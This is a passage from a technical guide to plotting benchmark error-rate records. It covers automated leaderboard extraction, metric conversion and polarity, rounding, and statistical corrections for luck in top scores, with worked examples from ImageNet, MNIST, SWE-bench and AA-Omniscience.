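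1. Sort the tables. A classifier looks for leaderboard tables, which compare the paper's main results with other work, and for ablation tables, which compare variants of the paper's own method. It discards the rest, such as lists of settings.

2. Label the cells. Each cell gets one of five labels: dataset, metric, model from this paper, model from another paper, or other. To decide, the software searches the paper for sentences that mention the cell's content. It hides the name itself in those sentences, so that the classifier has to learn from the context and cannot just memorise famous names.

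3. Gather context for each number. This includes the labelled cells in the same row and column, the caption, passages that refer to the table, the abstract and finally the whole paper.

4. Link the number to a task, a dataset and a metric. AxCell has a fixed list of such combinations, each of which is a leaderboard, and looks for telltale words. "SST-2", "binary" and "polarity", for instance, all point to one dataset of film reviews.

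5. Filter. The software drops numbers that belong to other papers' models and those with weak links. For each leaderboard it keeps only the paper's best score, which is the highest or the lowest depending on the metric.

The fourth step uses Bayes' rule. For a leaderboard k and pieces of evidence e₁, e₂ and so on,

P(k | evidence) ∝ P(k) × P(e₁ | k) × P(e₂ | k) × …

The formula treats the pieces as independent, which is false but keeps the calculation simple. AxCell also gives each mention some chance of being noise, such as a dataset name that belongs to a different cell. The fifth step depends on the metric's polarity. If the list wrongly marks accuracy as "lower is better", the software keeps the worst score in every paper.

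The usual measure of such systems combines precision P, the share of extracted records that are right, with recall R, the share of true records that the system found:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

On a test set of language-processing papers, AxCell had an F1 of 25.8% for complete records, compared with 7.5% for the best earlier system. When the score did not have to be correct, their F1s were nearly equal, at 61.9% and 59.2%. Both systems usually identified the benchmarks a paper reported on but often failed to match them with the right scores. On a larger set from Papers with Code, AxCell found 23% of the records, and 37% of what it extracted was correct. Its output is useful to a human reviewer but far too unreliable to plot directly.

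Later systems use a language model for most of these steps. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025), in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*, compared ten extraction methods and concluded that numerical scores were still extracted less accurately than the other fields. They cite a GPT-4-based system with an F1 of about 70% for scores, while F1 for tasks, datasets and metrics is typically above 80%. *MetaLead*, published in January 2026, found the reverse with newer models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 92.7% for scores alone, higher than for either datasets or metrics. Its F1 for complete records was only 48.9%, the highest of any model when the possible tasks, datasets and metrics were supplied in advance. Without such a list, the highest was 30.0%, from OpenAI's o4-mini.

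A complete record in *MetaLead* has six parts, and all six must be right. If each were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, only 53% of the records would be fully correct. Three kinds of mistake stand out:

- Confusing the training data with the test data, or naming them differently from the answer key. Some of these mismatches are harmless: "CoNLL-2003 English (test)" counts as wrong if the key has "CoNLL-2003 English".
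- Misjudging a result's role in the paper. GPT-4.1 labelled 24% of the main proposed methods as mere variations. Papers can be confusing here for people too, and one called a method a baseline in its text and "Ours" in its table.
- Leaving results out. When GPT-4o extracted a score it was right 95% of the time, but it found only 24% of the scores.

Of these, an omission distorts a best-so-far line the most if the missing score is a record. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, so current models probably do better.

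The collection by Park, Kang and colleagues, which also used GPT-4o, has much higher accuracy figures: 98.8% for the value, 100% for the metric and the model's name, 95% for the dataset and 86.3% for the prompting method. The task was easier because the software looked for only four models, in tables already selected for containing them. Each figure also covers only a single field. Multiplying them together, along with the 95% for the number of worked examples, suggests that about 77% of records were entirely correct. The figures come from 40 extracted records, so they don't account for results that the software missed, and one wrong value in 40 is compatible with a true error rate of up to 13%.

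The score also depends on how results are averaged. When Timmer, Wan and Hou repeated an earlier experiment, recall was 47.5% averaged over papers and 34.9% over all results together. Averaging over papers gives a paper with five results the same weight as one with fifty, and papers with more results are harder. *MetaLead* also averages over papers, so the share of individual results that its models got right may be lower than its headline figures.

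When drawing a curve, it makes sense to let software find candidate results and have a person check those that would set a record, since an accuracy of 98.8% still leaves 12 wrong values in every 1,000. Records are rare enough to make this practical. Xu and colleagues counted only 13 on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in 2025. Park, Kang and colleagues found that experts needed just under eight minutes per table, so checking a year of records at that speed would take less than two hours.

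### Checking the ImageNet rows

The EFF's ImageNet series is short enough to check by hand, and two of its rows raise questions. The 2014 row has VGG's error of 7.405%, although another team won that year. For 2013 it is unclear from the notebook whether the winner used outside training data. (The 2012 row, as noted earlier, is AlexNet's result without extra images.)

Google's team, GoogLeNet, won the 2014 classification contest, according to Google Research's *Building a deeper understanding of images*. The team's paper, *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014), reports a top-5 error of 6.67% and compares it with the leading entries from previous years.

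| Year | EFF's row | Best with provided data only | Best with outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 16.422% | 16.4% (AlexNet) | 15.3% (AlexNet) |
| 2013 | 11.743% | 11.7% (Clarifai) | 11.2% (Clarifai) |
| 2014 | 7.405% | 6.67% (GoogLeNet) | – |

The 2013 row is also an entry without outside data, so the series is consistent on that point. It therefore leaves out the lowest reported error rates, 15.3% in 2012 and 11.2% in 2013, which came from entries that used extra images from the full ImageNet collection. Either choice is defensible if the graph's label makes it clear, but mixing them is not, because going from 15.3% in 2012 to 11.7% in 2013 would show error falling by 23% instead of 28%.

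The 2014 row is a mistake under either rule. It is not VGG's best classification result, which was 7.3% in the contest. The competition's format probably explains the mistake. According to ImageNet (2014), the organisers merged classification and localisation into one contest that year, having previously accepted separate submissions. VGG came first in localisation and second in classification. Someone who copied the classification error from the top of a table ranked by localisation would pick up a VGG entry and believe it was the winner.

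The 6.8% error in VGG's paper is also easy to mistake for a contest result. The team achieved it after the contest with a different combination of networks. It is a real test result, but it would not have beaten GoogLeNet even if it had been entered.

Replacing 7.405% with 6.67% changes the 2014 fall in error from 37% to 43%, and the 2015 fall from 52% to 47%. The 12.5-fold improvement over the whole series is unaffected because the first and last points are the same. Google Research wrote in the announcement that GoogLeNet had doubled the quality of the previous year's results, but GoogLeNet would have needed an error below 5.9% to halve Clarifai's 11.7%.

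## Turning accuracy and other scores into error rates

Most papers report accuracy, so most points on an error curve come from a subtraction:

error rate = 1 − accuracy

To convert a percentage score to an error rate, subtract it from 100. The result is exactly the percentage of items answered wrong if each item is marked either right or wrong and all items count equally. Two error rates can be plotted on the same line only if they also share the same items and metric.

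Partial credit breaks the first condition. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual knowledge with 6,000 questions. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, and a reply of "25" counts as partially correct. The test's accuracy figure gives no credit for such a reply, so subtracting accuracy from 100% counts it as an error. If the test gave half a mark, subtraction would produce the share of marks lost rather than the share of questions answered wrongly.

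### Units and polarity

The EFF notebook, as noted earlier, mixes three units. These are the best values in five of its tables:

| Benchmark | Value in the notebook | What the value is | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.53 | Per cent correct | 3.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.29 | Per cent correct | 22.71% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 1.69 | Per cent wrong | 1.69% |
| MNIST | 0.21 | Per cent wrong | 0.21% |
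| ImageNet | 0.02251 | Fraction wrong | 2.251% |

Failing to convert accuracy to error can produce a believable curve. Suppose a program reads the accuracies in Eckersley and Nasser's CIFAR-10 column as error percentages and keeps the lowest value so far. Its line starts at 79.6% in July 2011, drops to 78.67% in June 2014 and ends at 75.86% in May 2015. These are the accuracies of weak systems, but plotted as errors they look like slow progress on a hard benchmark. The true lowest error fell from 20% to 3.47% between July 2011 and February 2015.

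Converting an error rate into a number of mistakes can reveal that a fraction has been misread as a percentage. ImageNet has 100,000 test images, so the winner's error of 0.02251, read as a fraction, is 2,251 mistakes. Read as a percentage, it would be 22.51 mistakes, which is impossible in a single run.

Polarity, meaning whether a higher or a lower value is better, causes similar trouble in large collections. Ott and colleagues found 662 metrics with a clear polarity and 87, about 12% of the total, that different benchmarks used in opposite directions. They attributed the conflicts to poor data quality and resolved them by hand, though their list of these decisions has only 85 entries. They then inverted the results for every metric where lower is better, so that every curve rose with progress. An error curve should fall with progress, so it requires inverting the metrics where higher is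 better instead.

Roughly one metric in eight is used inconsistently, so a metric's name is not enough to tell whether higher or lower values are better. It is safer to check the assumed direction against a known weak system on the same leaderboard, which should score toward the worse end.

### Rounding

Subtraction leaves a rounding error the same size in points but makes it much larger in proportion. An accuracy of 99.7%, rounded to one decimal, stands for anything from 99.65% to 99.75%. The error is therefore between 0.25% and 0.35%, or 0.3% give or take a sixth. At 70.0% accuracy, the same rounding shifts the 30% error by at most one part in 600. In general:

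relative uncertainty = half a unit in the last decimal place ÷ error rate

Rounding accuracy to one decimal place affects how large an improvement looks. If the best reported accuracy rises from 99.6% to 99.7%, the error rate appears to fall by a quarter, from 0.4% to 0.3%. The unrounded error rate could have barely changed, or it could have fallen by as much as 44%, from 0.45% to 0.25%.

A score rounded to one decimal place still gives the exact number of mistakes on a small test. With 1,000 items, each one is worth 0.1 percentage points, so 99.7% can only mean three mistakes. With 10,000 items, it could mean anything from 25 to 35. Some papers give the number of mistakes, and copying that number avoids the rounding.

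### Guessing

A program that guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with k options per question has an expected error of 1 − 1/k, which is 50% for two options, 75% for four and 90% for ten. Ott and colleagues point out that the baseline is different for an unbalanced test. If 90% of the items have the same answer, a program that always gives that answer has an error of 10%.

A simple model corrects for guessing. Suppose a system knows a share s of the answers and guesses the rest, with a chance g of being right each time. Its accuracy is s + (1 − s)g, and rearranging gives

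share of answers not known = 1 − s = error rate ÷ (1 − g)

If a system answers some questions correctly and picks at random on the rest, an error rate of 15% means that it picks at random on 30% of the questions in a two-option test, 20% in a four-option test and about 17% in a ten-option test. These figures are rough because real systems can often rule out some options.

Within one benchmark, the correction multiplies every error rate by the same number, so the curve moves up but every proportional fall stays the same. The correction matters when comparing error levels across benchmarks with different numbers of answer options.

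A trivial program can also do far better than chance. Eckersley and Nasser's notebook has a table for a visual question-answering test, in which programs answer multiple-choice questions about drawn scenes. A "blind" system, which is given the question but not the picture, got 61.41% right, and the best system in the table got 74.37%. Their error rates are 38.6% and 25.6%, so access to the picture and the best system's other advantages together removed only a third of the errors. Ott and colleagues would ideally use a simple program like this to set the floor of every benchmark, but for most benchmarks nobody has published the necessary figures.

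### Scores that are not shares of items

Thompson and colleagues compared progress across several tasks and needed one kind of number for all of them. They subtracted each score from 100 and put the results in a column headed "Error rate":

| Benchmark | Task | Metric | Score | "Error rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Answering questions about a text | F1 | 95.379 | 4.621% |
| CoNLL 2003 | Finding names in news reports | F1 | 93.5 | 6.5% |
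| MS COCO | Detecting objects in photographs | Box AP | 53.3 | 46.7% |
| WMT 2014 | Translating English into French | BLEU | 45.6 | 54.4% |

All four fall as systems improve, so each can show the direction of progress on its own benchmark. But none is the share of items answered wrongly, so it is misleading to compare their levels or expect them to reach zero.

Top-1 and top-5 accuracy each convert to error by subtraction from 100%, but no formula converts one into the other. Thompson and colleagues list an image model called NoisyStudent with ImageNet accuracies of 88.4% (top-1) and 98.7% (top-5), so its errors are 11.6% and 1.3%. The gap is the share of images for which the right label is among the model's second to fifth guesses, which the top-1 score doesn't measure.

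**F1.** As described earlier, F1 combines precision and recall. In terms of counts,

1 − F1 = (false + missed) ÷ (2 × found + false + missed)

Suppose a text contains 100 names. One system lists 100 names, 90 of them correct, so it has 10 false names and 10 missed ones. Its 1 − F1 is 20 ÷ 200, or 10%. Another system lists 80 names, all correct, and misses 20. Its 1 − F1 is 20 ÷ 180, or 11.1%. Both made 20 mistakes, but their rates differ because the denominator is the number of names the system listed plus the 100 in the text. The formula also leaves out the ordinary words that a system correctly ignored. The 6.5% for CoNLL 2003 equals the share of names missed only if the system listed as many names as the answer key contains.

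SQuAD also has a stricter metric, exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it is identical to one of the reference answers. Each answer is either right or wrong, so subtracting the score from 100% gives a true error rate. A language model called XLNet scored 89.90 on exact match and 95.08 on F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Those scores convert to errors of 10.1% on exact match and 4.9% on F1. Thompson and colleagues name exact match as SQuAD's criterion in their summary of benchmarks but use F1 in their projections, so a reader who combined the two would see the error fall by about half only because the metric changed.

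**Average precision.** In object detection, a program draws a box around each object and names it. A box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with the box in the answer key:

overlap = area that the two boxes share ÷ area that they cover together

Average precision (AP) summarises what share of a program's boxes are correct as it finds more of the objects. COCO's main score, box AP, is an average over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A box of the right size that is too far to one side can be off by a third of its width and still count as correct at the 0.5 threshold, but at 0.95 it must be off by less than 3%.

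The 46.7% in the table therefore depends heavily on the thresholds. The same system scored 71.9 at the 0.5 threshold alone, an "error" of 28.1%, and 35.5 on small objects, an "error" of 64.5%. None of these "errors" is the share of objects the system missed.

**BLEU.** This metric counts the word sequences that a machine translation shares with human reference translations. In its usual form,

BLEU = min(1, e^(1 − r/c)) × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

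Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the machine's translation that also occur in a reference, c is the length of the machine's translation and r is the length of the reference. The first factor lowers the score of translations shorter than the reference. Suppose the four shares are 80%, 60%, 45% and 35%, and the translation is 10% shorter than the reference. The first factor is then 0.895 and the second is 0.524, so BLEU is 0.469, or 46.9 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Subtracting this from 100 gives an "error rate" of 53%, even though four out of five words in the translation match the reference.

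A translation scores 100 on BLEU only if it is identical to a reference, so a faultless translation in different words can score far lower. Thompson and colleagues note that even a human translator may not reach 100, but their projections include a target of 10% "error", which is a BLEU score of 90. Under one of their two models, reaching it would take 10⁴³ billion operations. That figure is so high partly because good translators might miss the target too. It is better to leave BLEU in its own units and draw the best-so-far line as a running maximum.

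**Word error rate.** Speech recognition has a metric that is already an error rate, so it needs no subtraction:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

The count is the smallest number of changes that turns the reference into the program's output. The result can exceed 100%, so despite its name it is not a share. If a speaker says "thank you" and the program writes "tank ewe for call in", the output has two substitutions and three insertions. The reference has two words, so the WER is 5 ÷ 2, or 250%. Thompson and colleagues give accuracy as 1 − WER, which here would be −150%.

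WER can exceed 100% only when the output is longer than the reference. Otherwise the worst possible score is 100%, when every word is wrong or missing. Record error rates are far lower. The best system that Thompson and colleagues list for Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations, had a WER of 5.5%. But a program that rejects any error rate above 100% as a typing mistake will discard valid results for weak systems.

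### Averages over classes and tests

Subtracting an average accuracy from 100% gives an average error, but the result depends on what was weighted equally in the average. MSRC-21, the region-labelling benchmark on Benenson's list, has two accuracy measures. Per-pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels labelled correctly. Per-class accuracy is that share calculated separately for each object class and then averaged, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

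After subtraction, three systems in the EFF notebook compare as follows:

| System | Date | Per-class error | Per-pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCRF+CO | Jul 2010 | 23.0% | 13.0% |
| Harmony Potentials | Jul 2012 | 20.0% | 17.0% |
| Large FC CRF | Jul 2014 | 19.1% | 13.2% |

The second and third systems both set records when scored by class, but neither did when scored by pixel, and the 2010 result was still the best by that measure four years later. Mixing the two measures can therefore produce very different curves, depending on which scores are chosen.

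Composite scores average over different tests. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), the company behind AA-Omniscience, is a weighted average of nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. When version 5 came out in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with a score of 58. The remaining 42 points are not the share of tasks the model failed, partly because 5% of the index is "non-hallucination", a hallucination rate reversed so that higher is better. A model that lowered its hallucination rate by 40 percentage points would gain 2 points on the index without answering any more questions correctly.

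### Tests that allow "I don't know"

AA-Omniscience tells models to answer only if they are confident. Each reply is correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of each and N is their total, there are three candidates for an error rate:

- share not correct = 1 − accuracy = (p + i + a) ÷ N
- share answered wrongly = i ÷ N
- hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

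The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right. It is the share of wrong answers among the remaining questions, so multiplying it by 1 − accuracy gives the share answered wrongly. For two models in the paper by Jackson and colleagues, this works out as follows:

| Model | Accuracy | Not correct | Hallucination rate | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 61% | 81% | 49% |
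| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 84% | 26% | 22% |

GPT-5 has the lower error if error is meant to measure how much a model knows, but Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lower error if it is meant to measure how often a model misleads its user.

The measures can also change by different amounts over time. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy had risen only modestly. A chart of OpenAI's models would show a small drop in 1 − accuracy at GPT-6 Astra and a drop of 41 percentage points in the hallucination rate.

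A model can have the highest accuracy and still have a hallucination rate above 50%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the current version of the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. It did not answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. The questions it gets wrong or declines are presumably hard, and it still attempts most of them.

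GPT-6.2 Astra is second to Claude Fable 5.2 on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but neither is among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest, at 8%. A model can lower this rate just by declining to answer, and a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a program's net score of 0 would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

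For a curve of the lowest error rate, 1 − accuracy is most comparable to the curves for other benchmarks because it counts every question. The share of questions answered wrongly is also worth plotting if accuracy appears next to it. A hallucination rate needs its own graph, with its full definition in the label.

### Measuring the size of a fall

A fall in the error rate from 10% to 5% can be reported as 5 percentage points or as a ratio of new error to old, here 0.5. The point change reflects how many more items were answered correctly, but not how many mistakes were left to remove. The ratio accounts for the mistakes that were left, but a large relative fall may involve very few items, as when going from two mistakes to one on a test of 1,000 items halves the error rate.

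Ott and colleagues needed a measure that would work for thousands of benchmarks with different metrics. They divided each step by the whole improvement on that benchmark:

relative improvement: rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) ÷ (M − A)

Rᵢ is the i-th record, A is the first result and M is the last and best one. The steps rᵢ add up to 1. Subtracting every score from 100 or changing per cent to fractions leaves rᵢ the same, because the change cancels between the numerator and denominator. The comparison can therefore include benchmarks whose scores do not convert to error rates.

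However, rᵢ depends on when the series ends. On ImageNet, AlexNet reduced the error by 9.3 points in 2012, which is 57% of the total improvement in a series that ends in 2013 but 36% in one that ends in 2017. The measure also makes late progress look negligible. For example, the last ImageNet winner removed a quarter of the remaining error, but its relative improvement is only 3%. Finally, rᵢ doesn't show the size of the total improvement, so a benchmark on which error fell from 50% to 49% can have values of rᵢ as large as one on which it fell from 50% to 1%.

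Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, chose a different scale as the basis for forecasting new records. They took 435 benchmarks from Papers with Code whose metrics ran from 0% to 100%. The 318 metrics were measures of accuracy, precision or error, and the authors expressed all of them as error rates between 0 and 1. Some of these are therefore "error rates" only in the loose sense of the COCO figure above. They then converted each error rate p to log-odds:

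log-odds = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

At 10% error this is ln(0.10 ÷ 0.90) = −2.20, and at 5% it is ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) = −2.94, so the fall is 0.75. The table compares it with three other falls:

| Fall in error | Points | Share of previous error | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 5 | 5% | 0.75 |
| 50% to 45% | 5 | 10% | 0.20 |
| 10% to 5% | 5 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 2% to 1% | 1 | 50% | 0.70 |

Log-odds can take any value, so a forecast on this scale always converts back to an error between 0% and 100%. When errors are small, the scale is almost the same as a logarithmic one. It also stretches out when errors are near 100%, so a system's first few correct answers count as a large improvement. That suits very hard benchmarks, where going from 5% to 10% accuracy means solving twice as many problems, though the two scores may differ by only a few items.

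The choice of scale can change which improvement looks largest. In percentage points, AlexNet's improvement in 2012 was three times as large as the 2015 improvement from GoogLeNet's 6.67% error to 3.567%. In log-odds, the 2015 improvement was larger, at 0.66 compared with 0.57.

Log-odds are hard to read without converting them back, and they don't adjust for guessing. Zero on this scale means 50% error, which is chance level on a balanced two-option test but much better than chance on a four-option one. Erdil and Sevilla did not try other conversions, to avoid fitting their method too closely to the data, so their work does not show that this scale is better than the alternatives. Like a logarithmic scale, it also cannot represent a perfect score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, though wrong labels may make a perfect score impossible anyway.

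## Drawing the best-so-far line

Once all the scores are error rates in the same unit, a short program can draw the line. Deciding how far to trust the drops is harder, because every score depends partly on luck and the line shows only the lowest scores so far.

### The algorithm

1. Keep the results that share a benchmark version, a metric and an evaluation protocol, and take out any that their authors have withdrawn.
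2. Sort them by date, with the lowest error first within each date.
3. Mark the first result as a record. Then go down the list and mark each result whose error is strictly lower than that of the latest record.
4. Draw a horizontal line from each record to the date of the next one, and a vertical drop there.
5. Extend the last horizontal stretch to the day of the last search for new results, and no further.

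The MNIST table of Eckersley and Nasser has 36 results up to the middle of May 2015. Six of them are records:

| Date | Error | Mistakes in 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 0.56% | 56 |
| 2003 | 0.40% | 40 |
| 2006 | 0.39% | 39 |
| Mar 2010 | 0.35% | 35 |
| Jun 2012 | 0.23% | 23 |
| Jun 2013 | 0.21% | 21 |

A result of 0.23% from May 2015 sets no record, because the line already stands at 0.21%.

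When several results share a date, their order can change the number of records counted. In the same notebook's CIFAR-10 table, the lowest error before December 2012 is 11.21%. Four results are dated 3 December, including AlexNet's 11.0% and another paper's 9.5%. A program that reads the rows in table order counts two records that day, but it counts only one if it reads the lowest error first.

When two systems tie, as at the top of the SWE-bench Verified board with 79.2%, the strict comparison in step 3 leaves the record with the earlier one. But a rounding error can create a false record if one result was reported as an accuracy and the other as an error rate. A program that subtracts 79.2 from 100 usually gets 20.799999999999997, which is lower than 20.8. Comparing whole numbers of mistakes (104 for each system) avoids this.

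Results under different protocols need separate lines, such as one for SWE-bench Verified's bash-only board and one for its full board. An overall line can show the lowest error under any protocol if each record's label names the protocol, so that readers can see when a drop may come from better software instead of a better model.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's items are usually a small selection from all the items that its makers could have used. If the selection is random, the error rate e on N items differs from the error rate on all such items by a typical amount, the standard error:

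standard error = √(e × (1 − e) ÷ N)

If a system solves 80% of 500 tasks, the standard error of its error rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the system's underlying error rate could plausibly be from 16.4% to 23.6%.

MNIST has twenty times as many test items, but its records are much closer together. The 2012 and 2013 results differ by two images in 10,000, while the standard error of the lower one is 0.046 percentage points, or about 4.6 images.

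That calculation is too pessimistic for comparing two systems, because both faced the same images and a hard image counts against both. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, give a test that uses only the images on which the systems disagree. Let a be the number that only the older system got wrong and b the number that only the newer one got wrong. The newer system is better, with 95% confidence, if

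a − b ≥ 1.7 × √(a + b)

In the most favourable case for the 2013 record, the new system got right every image the old one did, plus two more. Then a is 2 and b is 0, and the difference of 2 is less than the required 2.4. If the systems disagreed on more than two images, the required difference would be larger.

According to Yadav and Bottou, four extra mistakes are enough to call one system worse. That threshold is slightly generous, because if two systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the newer system 6.25% of the time. The chance is 3.1% for five disagreements and 25% for two. The 2013 result is very weak evidence of a better system, but it is still a record because a best-so-far line shows what people reported.

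### Why the lowest score is usually too low

A system chosen because it had the lowest error is more likely to have had good luck than bad, while the two are equally likely for a system chosen in advance. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the winner tended to be a bidder who had overestimated the amount of oil.

Xu and colleagues simulated the simplest case, in which two systems with true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5% take a test of 500 tasks. The winner's score averages 51.5%, but its true rate averages only 50.3%, so the winning score is 1.2 points too high on average. The worse system wins 43% of the time. When the true rates are 50% and 60%, the better system almost always wins and the bias practically disappears.

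More competitors make it worse. Suppose ten systems all have a true error rate of 20% on 500 tasks, and their luck is independent. The lowest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard errors below the truth, so the reported record would be about 17.2%. If the ten results appeared one after another, the expected number of records would be

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

The first result is always a record, so the line would drop about twice even without any progress. Real systems often fail on the same tasks, so luck shifts their scores in similar ways, which reduces this effect.

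### Estimating the luck in a top score

Xu and colleagues developed a method for estimating how much of a leading score is luck. It needs a table that shows, for every task, which systems solved it. For SWE-bench Verified the table has 500 rows, one per task, and 173 columns, one per system. The method works as follows:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats. (The number is 500 to the power of 0.9, rounded down.) Each draw takes a whole row, so every system faces the same tasks.
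2. Score and rank all the systems on this smaller test.
3. Take the system that comes first and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the smaller test. The difference shows how much the draw favoured the winner.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268 ÷ 500), or 0.73, because a test of 268 tasks has more luck in it than one of 500.
6. Subtract the result from the top score on the board.

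The same steps work for second place, third place and so on. As a formula, with m tasks per draw out of N, the correction for position k is

√(m ÷ N) × average of (score on the smaller test − score on the full test)

where the average covers the systems that came k-th in the draws.

The draws are deliberately smaller than the benchmark. When systems are nearly equal, the gaps between their published scores are mostly luck, and a full draw of 500 tasks would give those gaps too much weight. In a simulation where the team knew every system's true ability, the winner's score was still off by an average of 0.46 points with full-size draws and 0.21 points with the smaller ones.

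Across 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and seven exceeded one point. The table shows six of the 14 benchmarks. The corrections were calculated from unrounded scores.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Systems | Top score | Corrected score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.78 | 82.93 | 3.86 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.00 | 65.93 | 3.07 |
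| SWE-bench, bash-only | 500 | 41 | 76.80 | 75.71 | 1.09 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.20 | 78.30 | 0.90 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.25 | 98.07 | 0.18 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.81 | 79.71 | 0.09 |

The two largest corrections are for tests with only 50 tasks. Halving the expected luck requires about four times as many tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, reducing it to half a point would require roughly 2,500 tasks.

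A correction that is small in points can be large relative to the error. The telecom leader's error is 1.75 points, and the correction raises it by about a tenth. The airline correction is 17 times as large in points but also raises the airline error by about a tenth.

### Does the correction work?

Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks into two random halves. They ranked the systems on one half, then looked up the winner's score on the other half, which had played no part in choosing it. Over 200 splits per benchmark, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average. After the correction, it was off by 0.73. (Both figures are larger than they would be for full benchmarks, because half a test has more luck in it.)

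The results varied a lot between benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction-following test it fell only from 7.83 to 3.22, and on the airline test the correction overshot by 1.59 points. A corrected record is still uncertain by a point or two, because the method reduces the average bias much more than the error in an individual score. In a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, the average bias of the winning score fell from 1.41 points to 0.21, but the typical error (root mean square) fell only from 1.97 to 1.55.

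Of the 13 rises in SWE-bench Verified's top score during 2025, seven were smaller than the 0.9 points of inflation estimated for the current leaders. This is a good reason to doubt any single small record, but it doesn't mean that all seven were luck. The previous leader's score was also inflated, so part of the inflation cancels out in the difference between the two scores. The estimate also comes from the February 2026 leaderboard, which had 173 systems, and inflation was probably lower when there were fewer. Applying the paired test to each new leader and the one before it would be a more direct way to check whether the gains were luck.

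The 13 rises as a group are hard to explain by luck, because chance would produce only about 5.7 records among 173 equally good systems over the board's whole history, counting the first entry. The order at the top is much less certain. In the random draws, the two leaders took 30.5% and 29.0% of the first places, and the third-place system took 26.4%. The team puts 13 systems in the leading group, meaning that the 500 tasks cannot reliably separate them.

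The method rests on assumptions that real benchmarks only partly meet:

- **Independent tasks.** The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified come from just 12 projects, and a system that copes well with one project may solve many of its tasks. Two ways of allowing for this gave corrections of 1.16 and 1.20 points, against 1.12 without it. (The 0.90 in the table is lower because it averages over the two tied positions.) On the telecom test, the correction rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points, though that test has only three groups of tasks.
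- **Near-ties at the top.** The mathematical proof assumes groups of equally good systems with clear gaps between groups. For a leader that really is far ahead, the correction tends to be too large. In the simulated contest between 50% and 60%, the true bias was below 0.01 points, but the correction averaged 0.18.
- **The size of the draws.** Smaller draws gave larger corrections on nearly every benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, 12 tasks per draw gave 1.91 points instead of 1.12.

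The correction accounts only for chance in which tasks a benchmark includes. It does not account for differences between repeated runs, contamination, developers publishing only their better results, or faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified.

It also leaves out noise from the grader. On WildBench and some other benchmarks, an AI model grades the answers. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 such grades and found that adding questions cannot remove one part of the noise, the tendency of a particular judge to favour particular systems. In simplified form,

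noise = (system × question) ÷ questions + (system × judge) ÷ judges + …

where each bracket is a variance. More questions shrink the first term but not the second. On a scale of 0 to 5, the smallest differences that the benchmarks could reliably detect ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points. The median of 60 improvements in published papers was 0.28 points, and all 17 improvements on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, were below that benchmark's limit. The panel of nine judges included a deliberately weak one, which raises the limits somewhat. When judges instead compared two answers side by side, this kind of noise nearly disappeared, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

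The method of Xu and colleagues needs task-by-task results for every system. These are rarely available for older benchmarks, so the method can seldom correct a whole historical curve. Where the data exist, it makes sense to leave the reported line unchanged and show the corrected value of the latest record beside it.

### Many attempts at one test set

Researchers have tested systems on the same MNIST images since the 1990s. Even if nobody trains on the test images, people keep the designs that score well on them, and over the years those designs may come to suit these images better than handwriting in general. The error rate would then fall further on MNIST than on other handwriting.

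An accident of history made it possible to check this. The creators of MNIST prepared 60,000 test images but distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them from the original collection of handwritten characters. They adjusted their image processing until its output matched the surviving training images almost pixel for pixel. A network called LeNet-5 had an error of 0.82% on the official test images and 0.81% on the reconstructed versions of the same images, so the reconstruction was close enough. They then tested old and new methods on the 50,000 lost digits:

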